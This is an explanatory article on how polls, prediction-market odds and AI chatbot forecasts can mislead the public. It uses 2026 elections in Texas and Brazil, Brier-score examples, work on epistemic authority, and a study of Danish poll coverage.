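# How Errors in Polls, Market Odds and AI Forecasts Spread into Public Belief

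## What is a forecast, and when does a forecasting tool count as an authority?

A forecast is a statement about an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. Election coverage often uses opinion polls, prediction-market odds and, increasingly, probabilities from AI systems as forecasts. News reports tend to quote these numbers as neutral facts, much as they would a temperature. But percentages from different tools can mean quite different things. An error in the tool, or a misunderstanding of a sound number, can pass through the newsroom to readers and on into other sources.

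The 2026 Texas Senate election can show all the tools in use. On 3 November, the Democrat James Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton in a state that had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1988.

### Five tools and one race

A poll turns answers from a sample of people into vote shares. Gibbs (2026), in the Newsweek article *James Talarico's chances of beating Ken Paxton*, reported that AtlasIntel questioned 1,678 people online in the last days of the campaign and found 51.3% for Talarico and 45.4% for Paxton. The firm gave a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points, the range within which random sampling alone would usually place the result. Total survey error is usually larger because it also includes errors from who agrees to answer and who actually turns out to vote. A New York Times/Siena College poll had Talarico seven points ahead, with a margin of 3.4 points on each candidate's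 share. The margin on a lead is nearly double that, because a point one candidate gains tends to come out of the other's share. Talarico's lead was therefore only just larger than its margin of error. Other late polls ranged from a six-point Talarico lead to a one-point Paxton lead, and included a tie.

A polling average combines many polls into one estimate. The RealClearPolitics average stood at 49% to 46.5%, according to Marsden's (2026) Newsweek article *James Talarico's chances of victory hit record high after best poll yet*. Averaging cancels much of the sampling noise, but not an error that all the polls share, such as one party's supporters hanging up more often on every pollster.

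An election model takes in polls and other data, such as past results and the size of past polling errors, and simulates the election many times. The expected vote share is a candidate's average share across the simulations, and the win probability is the percentage of simulations the candidate wins. Call the Map's *Texas Senate 2026 forecast* (2026), dated 26 October, had Talarico ahead of Paxton by 49.4% to 48.7% and gave him a 55% chance of winning. His chance was so close to even because the simulated results varied widely, with the middle 80% running from a seven-point Paxton win to an 8.4-point Talarico win. Newsweek's *Nate Silver outlines which races could decide control of Senate* reported that the forecaster's model put Talarico's chance at 60.7% at another stage of the campaign.

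Models also contain their makers' assumptions, which readers rarely see. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a case from the 2024 presidential race. Silver's model included the assumption that candidates rise in the polls after their party's convention. Kamala Harris's numbers stayed flat after hers, which the model counted in Donald Trump's favor. Trump's probability drifted up for two weeks and then back down, and no rival model or market price moved with it.

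A prediction market turns trades into a price. On Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known exchanges, people buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, and a price of 76 cents is reported as market odds of 76%. The day before the vote, Talarico stood at about 76% on Polymarket and 74% on Kalshi. Paxton stood at 26% on Polymarket, which brings the total there to 102% and suggests that prices and probabilities are not quite the same thing. The Columbia Journalism Review's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) points out that a market reports a single probability with no margin of error, and that nobody can really audit why the price is what it is.

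An AI forecaster answers a question with a probability, drawing on what its language model learned in training and any documents it can read. Part of the appeal, according to *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), is that language models cost less than new polls and need no traders. In an informal test described in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, the newsletter writer Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own model and then name the winners. All ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would take both chambers of Congress. Without the reading, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. The test is weak evidence because Wheeler asked for winners rather than probabilities and took only one answer from each chatbot. Still, most of the chatbots' apparent foresight came from what they read.

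Sources matter for the other tools too. On election day, Fisher (2026) noted in *US midterms 2026* that the models and the markets both draw, directly or indirectly, on polls and their past errors.

All five tools can report percentages, which makes them easy to confuse. Voting Monitor's *Texas U.S. Senate Race 2026*, a web page that tracks what chatbots tell voters, listed three figures for Talarico on 29 September: a 60% win probability from market odds, a 49% vote share from polls, and 46% from an "AI panel". The AI figure was how often eight chatbots picked Talarico when the site questioned them as if it were a voter, and the site labels it as not a forecast. The page then blended the three figures into a "composite" of 51%, and it is hard to say what that percentage measures.

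### Calibration and the Brier score

How would anyone know whether a probability was any good? One test is calibration, the match between stated chances and outcomes. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 80%, about 80% should happen. Another is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the gap, and average over all the forecasts:

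Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the same five two-candidate races, and the favourite wins four. Ann gives every favourite an 80% chance, Bob gives every candidate 50%, and Carl gives every favourite 100%.

| Race | Favourite | Ann (80%) | Bob (50%) | Carl (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | won | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | won | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |
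| 3 | won | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | won | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | lost | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Ann and Bob are both perfectly calibrated. Four of the five candidates Ann gave an 80% chance won. Bob gave a 50% chance to all ten candidates in five two-way races, and exactly five of them had to win. He could stay calibrated this way without knowing anything about the races, but his forecasts would never show which candidate was ahead. Ann gets a better Brier score than Bob. She also scores better than Carl, who picked the same candidates to win, because his one miss carried a full-point penalty.

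Forecasts score 0 only if they are certain and right every time. Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.16. Morris (2026) made a common mistake in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* by writing that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0.

Ann's favourite lost race 5, so her forecast was a miss, but an 80% chance of winning includes a 20% chance of losing. The loss is some evidence against her. If a rival had given the same favourite 60%, the loss would have had a 40% chance under the rival's forecast and a 20% chance under hers, so it would favour the rival two to one. That is a mild reason to prefer the rival, but far from proof. A longer record can provide stronger evidence. If eight of twenty 80% favourites lost, and the races were independent, sound forecasts would produce a result that bad only about 3% of the time. Elections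 on the same night are not independent, though, because one polling error can make several favourites lose together.

Successful forecasts deserve the same caution. Talarico's win is consistent with both Polymarket's 76% and Call the Map's 55%, and favours the market's forecast by a ratio of less than three to two. Morris, whose own model was being ranked, reported that it had the best House score of any forecaster, with 98% for the Democrats against 94.5% on Polymarket. But when a single event happens, the forecast that gave it the highest probability always scores best, so a person who had said 100% on no evidence would have beaten them all. Morris also reported beating Kalshi on all 95 days from August in both chambers, but those daily forecasts were all about the same two outcomes. Morris acknowledges in the article that very small modelling differences could have reordered the House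 ranking.

### Taking a source's word

Few readers compute a Brier score. They see a number and either believe it or don't. Philosophers say a source has epistemic authority when people accept its claims in place of their own judgement.

Linda Zagzebski gave a strong version of the idea in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, and Baril's review of the same title lays out the argument. On Zagzebski's account, the fact that an authority believes something replaces my other reasons for and against it, rather than being added to them. I am justified in this when I conscientiously judge that following the authority is more likely than working it out myself to give me a belief that survives my later reflection. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS units as authorities, so a forecasting tool does not need beliefs or intentions to be one. The usual argument for replacement is about track records.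 If a source is right more often than I am, mixing in my own hunches makes the result less accurate.

The view that people should replace their own reasons with an authority's runs into problems with probabilities. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects that replacement goes wrong when the authority and the follower already lean the same way, each to some degree. For example, if a reader starts from even odds and has evidence that would justify 60%, and a model has separate evidence that justifies 70%, the combined evidence supports about 78%. A reader who replaces her reasons with the model's forecast stops at 70% and loses the information in her own evidence. But if her evidence is the same polls the model used, 70% is right, and adding her own view would count the polls twice. So whether she should replace her reasons or combine them with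 the forecast depends on where she and the model got their information.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He thought track records might be the best. A novice cannot check today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can, and a person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Forecasts suit this test unusually well because elections end and contracts pay out, but some events are too rare to provide a long track record. Texas, for example, holds few Senate races.

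Counting heads is riskier, and Goldman showed why with a short calculation. Let H be "Talarico will win". If source X backs H, a reader's odds on H should change by the factor

P(X backs H, if H is true) / P(X backs H, if H is false).

If source Y backs H as well, the reader multiplies by a second factor:

P(Y backs H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y backs H, given that X does and H is false).

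When Y copies X every time, both parts of the second factor equal 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y copies X only 80% of the time, provided Y is as likely to copy X when X is wrong as when X is right. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Coady may have a point when followers choose their leader carefully, because their choice is then evidence too. Wheeler's ten chatbots made no such choice, because Wheeler told all of them what to read.

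Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some can be authorities, because authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know than the user. But it also argues that users should treat an AI system's output as one weighty reason among others, rather than letting it replace their own reasons. AI systems are opaque and don't show the hesitation that can warn a listener not to rely on a human expert, so users may come to think them infallible.

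Lange's rule is to defer to a recognised authority unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, the system shows signs of systematic bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably did not consider. A Texan who looked at Call the Map's 26 October forecast on the eve of the vote had some reason not to defer to it, since the markets were about 20 points higher and the Siena poll had come out since.

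Together, these accounts suggest that deferring to a forecasting tool is justified when the tool has a scored record on the same kind of question, that record is better than the reader could achieve alone, and none of Lange's exceptions applies. Lange concludes that few current AI systems will easily qualify.

People often trust a forecaster on questions its record doesn't cover. According to CJR, Silver's accurate calls in 2008 and 2012 persuaded people that somebody had found the "secret sauce" of election prediction, until Trump won in 2016. CJR also reports that sport made up almost 90% of trading volume on Kalshi in 2025. A good overall record on such an exchange may mostly reflect sports forecasts, yet its Senate odds appear under the same name and in the same format. A single correct forecast can have a similar effect. WBAP's *Polymarket Saw Paxton's Texas Defeat Coming* (2026) praises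 Polymarket in its headline, though the article also covers its misses in other statewide races. People may overextend an AI system's record even more easily because, as Lange warns, users who have seen a system do well in general may assume it has already considered whatever they know.

### Where an error can get in

Between the tool and the public's belief there are five points at which an error can enter.

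The tool itself may be off, through a skewed sample, say, or an assumption like the one about convention polls.

Then someone chooses which figures to report. Marsden's article led with Talarico's best poll from a nationally recognised pollster, which showed a seven-point lead, and gave the 2.5-point average further down. Both figures were accurate, but a reader who stopped early would have seen only the larger one.

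Headlines can also misdescribe forecasts. That article's headline tied Talarico's "chances of victory" to a poll, which measures vote share. On election night, *Talarico Odds Surge* (Austin, 2026) on the news site Mediaite called market odds of just over 90% a "lock". If the odds are accurate, a candidate at 90% loses one time in ten. Talarico won, so the result didn't expose the overstatement, and headline writers have little reason to avoid the word next time.

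Readers can also misinterpret a forecast, even when the tool and the report are both sound. Nathaniel Rakich, a former FiveThirtyEight editor, told CJR that people see a 70% chance and round it up to 100%.

The last step is repetition. Someone copies the number without its date or source, or feeds it into another tool, and when it reappears it looks like fresh confirmation. This now takes little human handling. For example, one language model wrote Voting Monitor's daily summary of the Texas race, and another checked the numbers.

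## How accurate are the polls and market odds that get quoted?

Polls and market odds can be wrong before journalists report them. Polls usually miss by more than their published margins of error, and researchers still disagree about whether market odds are more accurate.

### How far polls miss

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, 2018) compared 4,221 late-campaign polls with the results of 608 state-level American races held between 1998 and 2014. The typical error on a candidate's share was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margins implied. For a poll of 800 people, random sampling alone would give a typical error of about 1.8 points, and the pollster would report a margin of plus or minus 3.5. Given the errors found in the study, that margin would need to be closer to plus or minus 7 to include the result 95% of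 the time.

Polls of the same race also tend to miss in the same direction, by about two points on average in that study. Averaging polls doesn't remove this shared error. Suppose the shared error is typically 2 points and each poll's independent error is typically 2.9 points. The typical total error of one poll is then √(2² + 2.9²), or 3.5 points. Averaging ten polls reduces it to 2.2 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 2.0.

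The direction of the shared error has varied. *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026) reports Gelman's estimate that polls overstated Democratic support by two or three points in the last three presidential elections but had only small errors in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. The political scientist Robert Erikson sees the same split in state polls, where Republican Senate candidates did better than their polls only when Donald Trump was on the ballot. Gelman tentatively attributes the split to turnout, because the occasional voters whom pollsters struggle to reach leaned Republican in recent presidential elections and fewer of them vote in midterms.

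Pollsters have tried to correct for this. By 2024 almost 70% of national polls weighted their samples by party or past vote, meaning that they counted some respondents more heavily so that the sample matched the known political balance. But a reader can't adjust the polls by subtracting two points from every Democrat's numbers, because polls sometimes understate Democrats. In November 2025 the RealClearPolitics average understated the Democrat's lead by about 10 points in New Jersey's race for governor and by five in Virginia's.

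Polling errors are also correlated across states. If Republicans in Ohio are less willing than Democrats to answer pollsters, Republicans in Michigan probably are too, so the polls in most of the close races can miss in the same direction. Small leads in six states are therefore much weaker evidence of a majority than they look.

### Do market odds improve on polls?

Betting prices were a good guide to election results before scientific polling existed. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, a working paper by Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf, bettors in New York picked the winner of almost every presidential election between 1884 and 1940.

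Erikson and Christopher Wlezien studied presidential betting from 1880 onwards and found that the betting markets' advantage disappeared once polling began. Croucher reports that election-eve prices then added nothing to the polls' predictions, and where they differed from the polls "they added error rather than further accuracy." In 1948 bettors, like the polls, favoured Thomas Dewey over Harry Truman, at odds of nearly 9 to 1, and Dewey lost. An earlier study by the same pair compared polls with the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by University of Iowa faculty for research. Forecasts based on adjusted polls beat the Iowa prices 87% of the time. The adjustment matters because a raw poll measures opinion on the day, and early leads tend to shrink. Wlezien points out that this work predates Kalshi and Polymarket, which might do better.

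The 2024 election seemed to show that they do. Crane and Strumpf scored exchanges and poll-based models daily over the last month of the campaign. The average Brier scores (lower is better) were as follows.

| Forecaster | Presidency | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts only) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – |
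| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.108 | – |

The presidential column scores one event thirty times, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Trump's average chance of winning was 57% to 60% on the large exchanges and 50% or 51% in the models. His win was only 1.16 times as likely under a 58% forecast as under a 50% forecast. Scoring the seven battleground states separately doesn't add much, since Trump won all seven. The Senate column covers more outcomes, and the exchanges and FiveThirtyEight nearly tied on it.

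The model was clearly more accurate than Kalshi in the House districts. Kalshi had opened those contracts six days before the vote, and they drew $236,000, against $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. Crane and Strumpf, who used data that Kalshi supplied, suggest that so little money gave traders little reason to get the price right. They also say the sample is too small to rule out bad luck. Either way, a newspaper quoting Kalshi's odds on a House district was relying on a far smaller market than one quoting its presidential odds.

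Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, also judged Polymarket more accurate than the 2024 polls, particularly in swing states. But they compared Polymarket's win probabilities with the polls' vote shares, which are different quantities.

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examines more than 2,500 political contracts traded on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, with over two billion dollars in transactions. On PredictIt, an exchange with low betting limits, 93% of markets predicted the outcome correctly, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

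These percentages measure how often a market did better than chance at pointing to what happened, based on prices from the eve of election night, not whether its prices were well calibrated. If Polymarket had listed only close contests and priced every favourite at 67 cents, 67% would be a perfect result. The later version of *Prediction Markets?* specifies that the Kalshi and Polymarket figures cover all active political markets, so each exchange is graded on its own mix of easy and hard questions. That probably explains how Polymarket could come last here and first in Crane and Strumpf's presidential comparison, where everyone forecast the same race.

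Clinton and Huang's evidence on prices is harder to explain away. Identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the gaps peaked in the final two weeks, when the most people were watching. If one exchange sells a contract at 55 cents and another sells the same contract at 60, at least one price is wrong as a probability.

### Why a price of 80 cents need not mean an 80% chance

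Fees explain some of the difference. A contract at 97 cents can earn at most 3 cents, and a fee can take most of that, so traders have little reason to push the price to 99. PredictIt's fees and betting limits held its near-certain contracts below a dollar in 2020. Prices for the two sides of a race can also add up to more than a dollar, as Talarico's and Paxton's did on Polymarket. Dividing Talarico's 76 cents by the total of $1.02 gives an implied probability of about 74.5%. Researchers routinely make this correction, but news reports usually omit it.

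A price also depends on how much money each trader brings. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006 that a market price is not an average of what traders believe. Suppose all traders bet all their money on whichever side they think is underpriced. People holding $800,000 believe a candidate has an 85% chance, and people holding $200,000 believe the chance is 10%. The price settles at 80 cents, because at that price the first group can buy a million contracts for the candidate and the second group, paying 20 cents each, can buy a million against. Yet the average belief, weighted by money, is 70%. Under these betting rules, that average could be anywhere from 64% to 96% when the price is 80 cents.

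The relationship between the price and traders' beliefs depends on their attitudes to risk. If they bet more cautiously, in proportion to their wealth and to how wrong they think the price is, the price equals the money-weighted average of their beliefs. Crane and Strumpf use this assumption as their benchmark. Some traders may not be trying to forecast. An investor whose shares would fall if one candidate won might knowingly overpay for that candidate's contract as insurance.

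Critics worry more about who the traders are. On Kalshi in 2024, 86% of election traders were male and half were under 30. Crane and Strumpf found that this did not bias the price, because people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Harris, but they bet too little to affect the price much. Avoiding bias seems to depend on letting active traders bet heavily. In 2016, PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, and registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

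Heavy betting can give one person a large influence on the price. During the last month of the 2024 campaign, one Polymarket trader built a reported position of more than $30 million on Trump, and Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of the gap came from that trader, and whether people can move prices on purpose is a separate question.

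Market prices can overstate the chances of long shots. Thomas Gruca, who directs the Iowa market, and Thomas Rietz compared their exchange with Kalshi in a July 2026 working paper. They found that contracts selling for about 20 cents on Kalshi paid out less than 1.5% of the time, according to The Highland County Press' *Prediction markets missed Brazil; U.S. midterms are the big test*. In the 44 Iowa election markets they examined, prices matched results well, however large or active the market was. A reader might discount this a little because the researchers were comparing their own market with a rival, and because contracts on the same election win and lose together. Erikson and Wlezien had also found that traders overvalued long shots on the Iowa market. Gruca says he can't tell what Kalshi's prices have done since the data collection ended.

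If long shots priced at 20 cents did win less than 2% of the time, their opponents in two-way races, priced at about 80 cents, should have won more than 98% of the time. The usual overpricing of long shots therefore makes an 80-cent favourite safer than its price suggests.

Gruca blames momentum, saying that traders buy because a price is rising, even when nothing about the election has changed. Clinton and Huang found that one day's price change was only weakly related to the next day's, or tended to reverse. That looks more like overshooting and correction than long runs in one direction, but in both cases traders are reacting to price movements. A headline about a candidate "surging" in the odds may reflect little else.

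### The Brazilian runoff

On 25 October 2026 Brazilians chose between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. Morales (2026), in *Datafolha Poll Has Flávio 51%, Lula 49%*, called the pollster's final survey a technical tie, meaning that the gap was within the margin of error.

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, however, had heavily favoured Bolsonaro for three weeks. On the Saturday before the vote, The Rio Times' *Brazil Bettors Back Flávio Bolsonaro at 83%* (2026) reported that his odds had risen from 76.7% the day before, while Datafolha had the two men level at 50%. On the morning of the runoff, both exchanges had Bolsonaro at roughly 80%.

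Lula won by 51.78% to 48.22%, a gap of about 4.4 million votes, according to Santos (2026) in *Lula Leads Split Brazil, 99.9% Counted*. The odds had reversed while officials were still counting. Mendoza (2026), in *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish*, recorded a 91% price for Lula at 7:20 that evening, when the count stood at 50.4% to 49.6%.

Datafolha's final poll missed Bolsonaro's share by 2.8 points and the gap between the candidates by about 5.6. That error is ordinary compared with those of the American polls described above. It attracted little ridicule because the poll had shown a close race and the result was fairly close.

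Landymore (2026) ridiculed the odds in an article for the technology site Futurism, headlined *"Prediction" Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election*. The article described Bolsonaro as Polymarket's "overwhelming favorite", which overstates odds of about 80%.

Financial markets also fell after the result. The Ibovespa, Brazil's main share index, closed down 13.88% on the Monday (Mann, 2026, *Brazil Stocks Fall 13.9% After Lula's Win*). The real lost more than 8% against the dollar after a result that investors had not expected, according to MercoPress' *Brazil's real plunges more than 8% and São Paulo stocks slump* (2026).

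The crash alone doesn't show that serious investors had also put Bolsonaro at 80%. Before the vote, a share price should sit between its value under Bolsonaro and its value under Lula, closer to its value under the likelier winner. If investors gave Bolsonaro an 80% chance, a fall of 13.9% means that shares were worth more under him than under Lula by about 17% of their earlier price. If they thought the race was even, the same fall means the difference was about 28%. Nobody can work out the odds from the fall without knowing this difference. Investors and bettors could also see each other's prices, so agreement between them would be weak confirmation.

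Several people defended the odds. Rybaltowski (2026), in *Lula's upset not indicative of prediction market flaws, experts say*, on a gambling trade site, presented the result as further evidence that traders can change their minds. This is a weak defence because a price that moves once officials start publishing votes is following the count, which anyone could do. The change also came too late to help people who had read "83%" the day before. The headline of the Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) makes a better argument, since an event with a 20% chance can still happen.

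A third defence of the odds came from a Polymarket trader known as FhantomBets, who said afterwards that professional traders had given Lula a 30% to 40% chance, and blamed small bettors for inflating Bolsonaro's price (EconoTimes, *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula's Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%*, 2026). If this is true, it criticises the odds more than it defends them. A professional who believed in a 35% chance could buy Lula at 20 cents and expect a 75% return, and enough such purchases would have raised the price. Either the professionals lacked the money or were unwilling to risk it, or they were less sure beforehand than they remember.

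The strongest criticism of the 80% odds on Bolsonaro is that a final poll of 51 to 49 didn't justify them. This would be true even if he had beaten Lula. If a single poll's typical error is 3.5 points and errors follow a bell curve, a candidate with that lead wins about 61% of the time. With a good average of many polls and a typical error of 2.2 points, the figure rises to about 68%. Odds of 80% would require a typical error of about 1.2 points, far better than the American record. Brazilian polls may behave differently, and traders may have had other polls or private information that pointed more strongly to Bolsonaro. Without something like that, 80% was too high on the Saturday.

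### How much one miss proves

Lula's win by itself is modest evidence against the odds, and far from enough to show that they were "comically wrong". He was twice as likely to win if his true chance was 40% as if it was the market's 20%, the same ratio as when Ann's 80% favourite lost. Someone who had thought 20% was 10 times as likely to be right as 40% should now think it 5 times as likely.

Critics could point to other misses in 2026. Croucher noted two Democratic primary winners whose chances Kalshi had put below 10%. Angie Nixon won the party's Senate nomination in Florida, and David Crowley won its nomination for governor in Wisconsin. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which cited an upset in Serbia and reported that traders appeared to have got the next Israeli prime minister wrong.

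An upset at single-digit odds is stronger evidence of wrong odds than Lula's was. If Kalshi's price was 9 cents and a critic would have said 27%, one such win favours the critic's estimate by 3 to 1, and two independent wins favour it by 9 to 1. But the critic didn't say 27% in advance, and people picked out these two primaries only after knowing the results. Exchanges list many candidates with small chances. If twenty candidates each have a true 5% chance of winning, independently of one another, at least one will win 64% of the time. Journalists will then write about the winner and ignore the other nineteen.

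Gruca and Rietz counted Kalshi's contracts systematically and found that long shots had been priced much too high. Anyone who knew only about Nixon, Crowley and Lula would conclude that they were priced too low, so hand-picked misses can mislead people even about the direction of the error.

If five candidates in independent races each have an 80% chance of winning, all five will win only 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), and at least one will lose the other 67%. Shortly before the midterms, Croucher wrote that bad luck would be a poor explanation if another 80% favourite lost so soon after Brazil. But with a handful of such favourites on the ballot, it was more likely than not that at least one would lose, even if every price was exactly right.

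The results of elections held on the same night are correlated. In The Highland County Press, Rietz compares them to the weather. A 25% chance of rain in Washington, Baltimore and two nearby cities doesn't mean that it will rain in one of the four, because a band of showers tends to hit all of them or none. If five 80% favourites depended entirely on the same national swing, there would be an 80% chance of no upsets and a 20% chance of five. Five upsets in one night would then be no stronger evidence against the odds than one.

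It takes many races to show that a forecaster is inaccurate. Suppose an exchange prices favourites at 80% but only 60% of them win. Each loss is then 2 to 1 evidence for the 60% figure over the 80% figure, and each win is 4 to 3 evidence the other way. On average, it would take about thirty independent races for the evidence to reach 20 to 1 against the exchange, and a single election night may not have that many.

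### The 2026 midterms

The midterms on 3 November gave forecasters dozens of races to predict at once. The next morning, Williams (2026) reported in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that the markets had largely outperformed late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Those races were again hand-picked, and a poll that shows a tie does not predict a winner.

The New York Times compared markets with election models over the whole campaign. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), markets performed no better than the models for most of the race, but did better as election day neared and "as forecasts and polling became stale." In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, Morris (2026) adds that the Times graded only individual races, and that Morris's own model came first over the whole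 cycle. Morris concedes that the markets were better on individual races in the final days.

This pattern makes sense if market prices mostly reflect the polls. Gelman sees prices as bettors' view of the polls plus clues such as early voting, and those clues arrive late. Yglesias (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, that the markets seemed to add little to polling.

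Other scorecards differ on which forecaster was most accurate. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the company's own panel of skilled human forecasters with Polymarket's odds from the day before the vote on 16 Senate races. The panel scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better, assuming the Democrat would win the uncalled race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. For the House, Mark's Math's *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (2026) found, to the blogger's surprise, that Polymarket had beaten Nate Silver's model, but warned against generalising from one contest.

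Nearly three-quarters of Good Judgment's lead in scores comes from three races. Iowa alone accounts for about two-fifths of the lead. The panel gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance there, Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. The other two races are Ohio and Michigan, where the panel was nine to eleven points more confident than Polymarket in the Democrats who won.

In all three races, the panel did better because it leaned further towards the Democrats in a good year for Democrats. The same pattern held for control of the Senate. Morris lists final Democratic chances of 82% from Silver, 79% from Morris's own model, 76% on Polymarket and 75.5% on Kalshi. The Democrats won, so the forecasts that gave them higher chances got better Brier scores. In 2024 the markets scored best because they had leaned further towards Trump than the models did, and Trump won. Because the races in each election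 followed a strong national pattern, the two elections are closer to two tests than to hundreds. They can't settle whether markets or models are better in general, and they give a reader little reason to prefer one over the other when both are quoted in September.

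## What happens to a poll on its way into the news?

Most people never read a pollster's report and hear about a poll only from a news story, after a journalist has decided to cover it and chosen what the story will be about. Even a sound poll can mislead people at this stage, because journalists look for change and most polls show very little change.

### Four years of Danish polls

Published poll stories alone don't show which polls journalists ignored. For *Transforming Stability into Change*, Larsen and Fazekas (2019) therefore worked with Danish pollsters and news outlets to list all 487 voting-intention polls that eight firms conducted between the 2011 election and the 2015 campaign. They then collected 4,147 articles about these polls from nine newspapers, their websites and those of two national broadcasters. Seventy-five polls got no articles, and one got 131, partly because it put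 the prime minister's party at a record low of 16.9%.

A poll's overall change is half the sum of every party's gain or loss since the same firm's previous poll, ignoring plus and minus signs, so if one party takes two points from another, the change is two. In 90% of the polls studied, the overall change was below 5.5 points, compared with 16 points between the 2011 and 2015 elections. In 82% of the polls, no party's change was statistically significant, meaning larger than random sampling alone would usually produce.

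Even the other 18% are weak evidence of movement. Each poll involved eight tests, one per party, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, about a third of the polls would have shown at least one "significant" change even if no Dane had changed their mind. The tests aren't quite independent, and pollsters' weighting probably smooths the results, but chance could explain most of the changes in these polls. Danish opinion did shift over the four years, but too slowly to show up reliably from one poll to the next.

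In choosing which polls to cover, journalists favoured those that differed more from the previous poll. A poll with a change of 4.9 points got about 9.4 articles, and one with a change of 1.8 points got about 5.7. Larsen and Fazekas call this close to twice as many, but it is about 65% more. The same pattern held among the 392 polls with no significant change for any party, so the extra articles were largely a response to noise. Polls with larger changes also appeared in more outlets.

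However, the correlation between change and the number of articles was only about 0.2. Financial ties between outlets and polling firms mattered more. The paper's estimates imply that an outlet ran roughly seven times as many articles about a firm's polls if it had an agreement with that firm.

Once journalists had picked a poll, they usually presented it as a change. In 58% of articles, the headline described a party or bloc gaining or losing support. Three assistants coded a sample of the articles by hand, and a program trained on their answers labelled the rest, matching the human coders on about 84% of headlines. The size of the change had no detectable effect on whether the headline reported a gain or loss.

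The body of the article seldom corrected the impression. Some 86% of articles didn't mention uncertainty at all. Articles about high-change polls had about two-thirds lower odds of mentioning it than articles about low-change polls, and about 50% higher odds of quoting a politician or expert. Readers have little reason to doubt that a party is losing support when its leader is explaining why. *Reporting Public Opinion*, a 2021 book by the same researchers that adds British evidence, argues that polls showing change also get more attention after publication. According to Larsen's summary in *New book*, the public, pundits and politicians are more likely to share and respond to them.

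These figures don't show how many of the articles were wrong, because polls with larger changes get more articles and a headline may compare a poll with a much older one. The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, nevertheless reports that most of the 4,147 stories wrongly described differences between polls. Larsen and Fazekas did not measure that, so the website overstated their finding.

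### Why "gains two points" is not supported

Suppose a firm polls 1,000 people and finds a candidate at 48%. Its next poll, of another 1,000 people, has her at 50%. The typical sampling error of a share p in a poll of n people is

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

which is about 1.58 points for each of these polls. Both polls contain errors, so the typical error of the difference between them is larger: √(1.58² + 1.58²), or 2.23 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error for the change, about 4.4 points.

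The candidate's change is therefore 2 points, plus or minus 4.4, which ranges from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 6.4. If her support hadn't moved at all, two such polls would still differ by two points or more 37% of the time. The firm would need about 4,800 people in each poll for a two-point gain to be statistically significant.

Journalists who know about margins of error can still misapply them to a change between two polls. Each poll has a margin of about 3.1 points, but the margin for the change is about 4.4. Comparing a four-point gain with 3.1 would wrongly make it look statistically significant. Checking whether the two polls' ranges overlap is too strict. If the candidate had gone from 48% to 53%, the ranges would overlap slightly, but the five-point gain would still be larger than 4.4.

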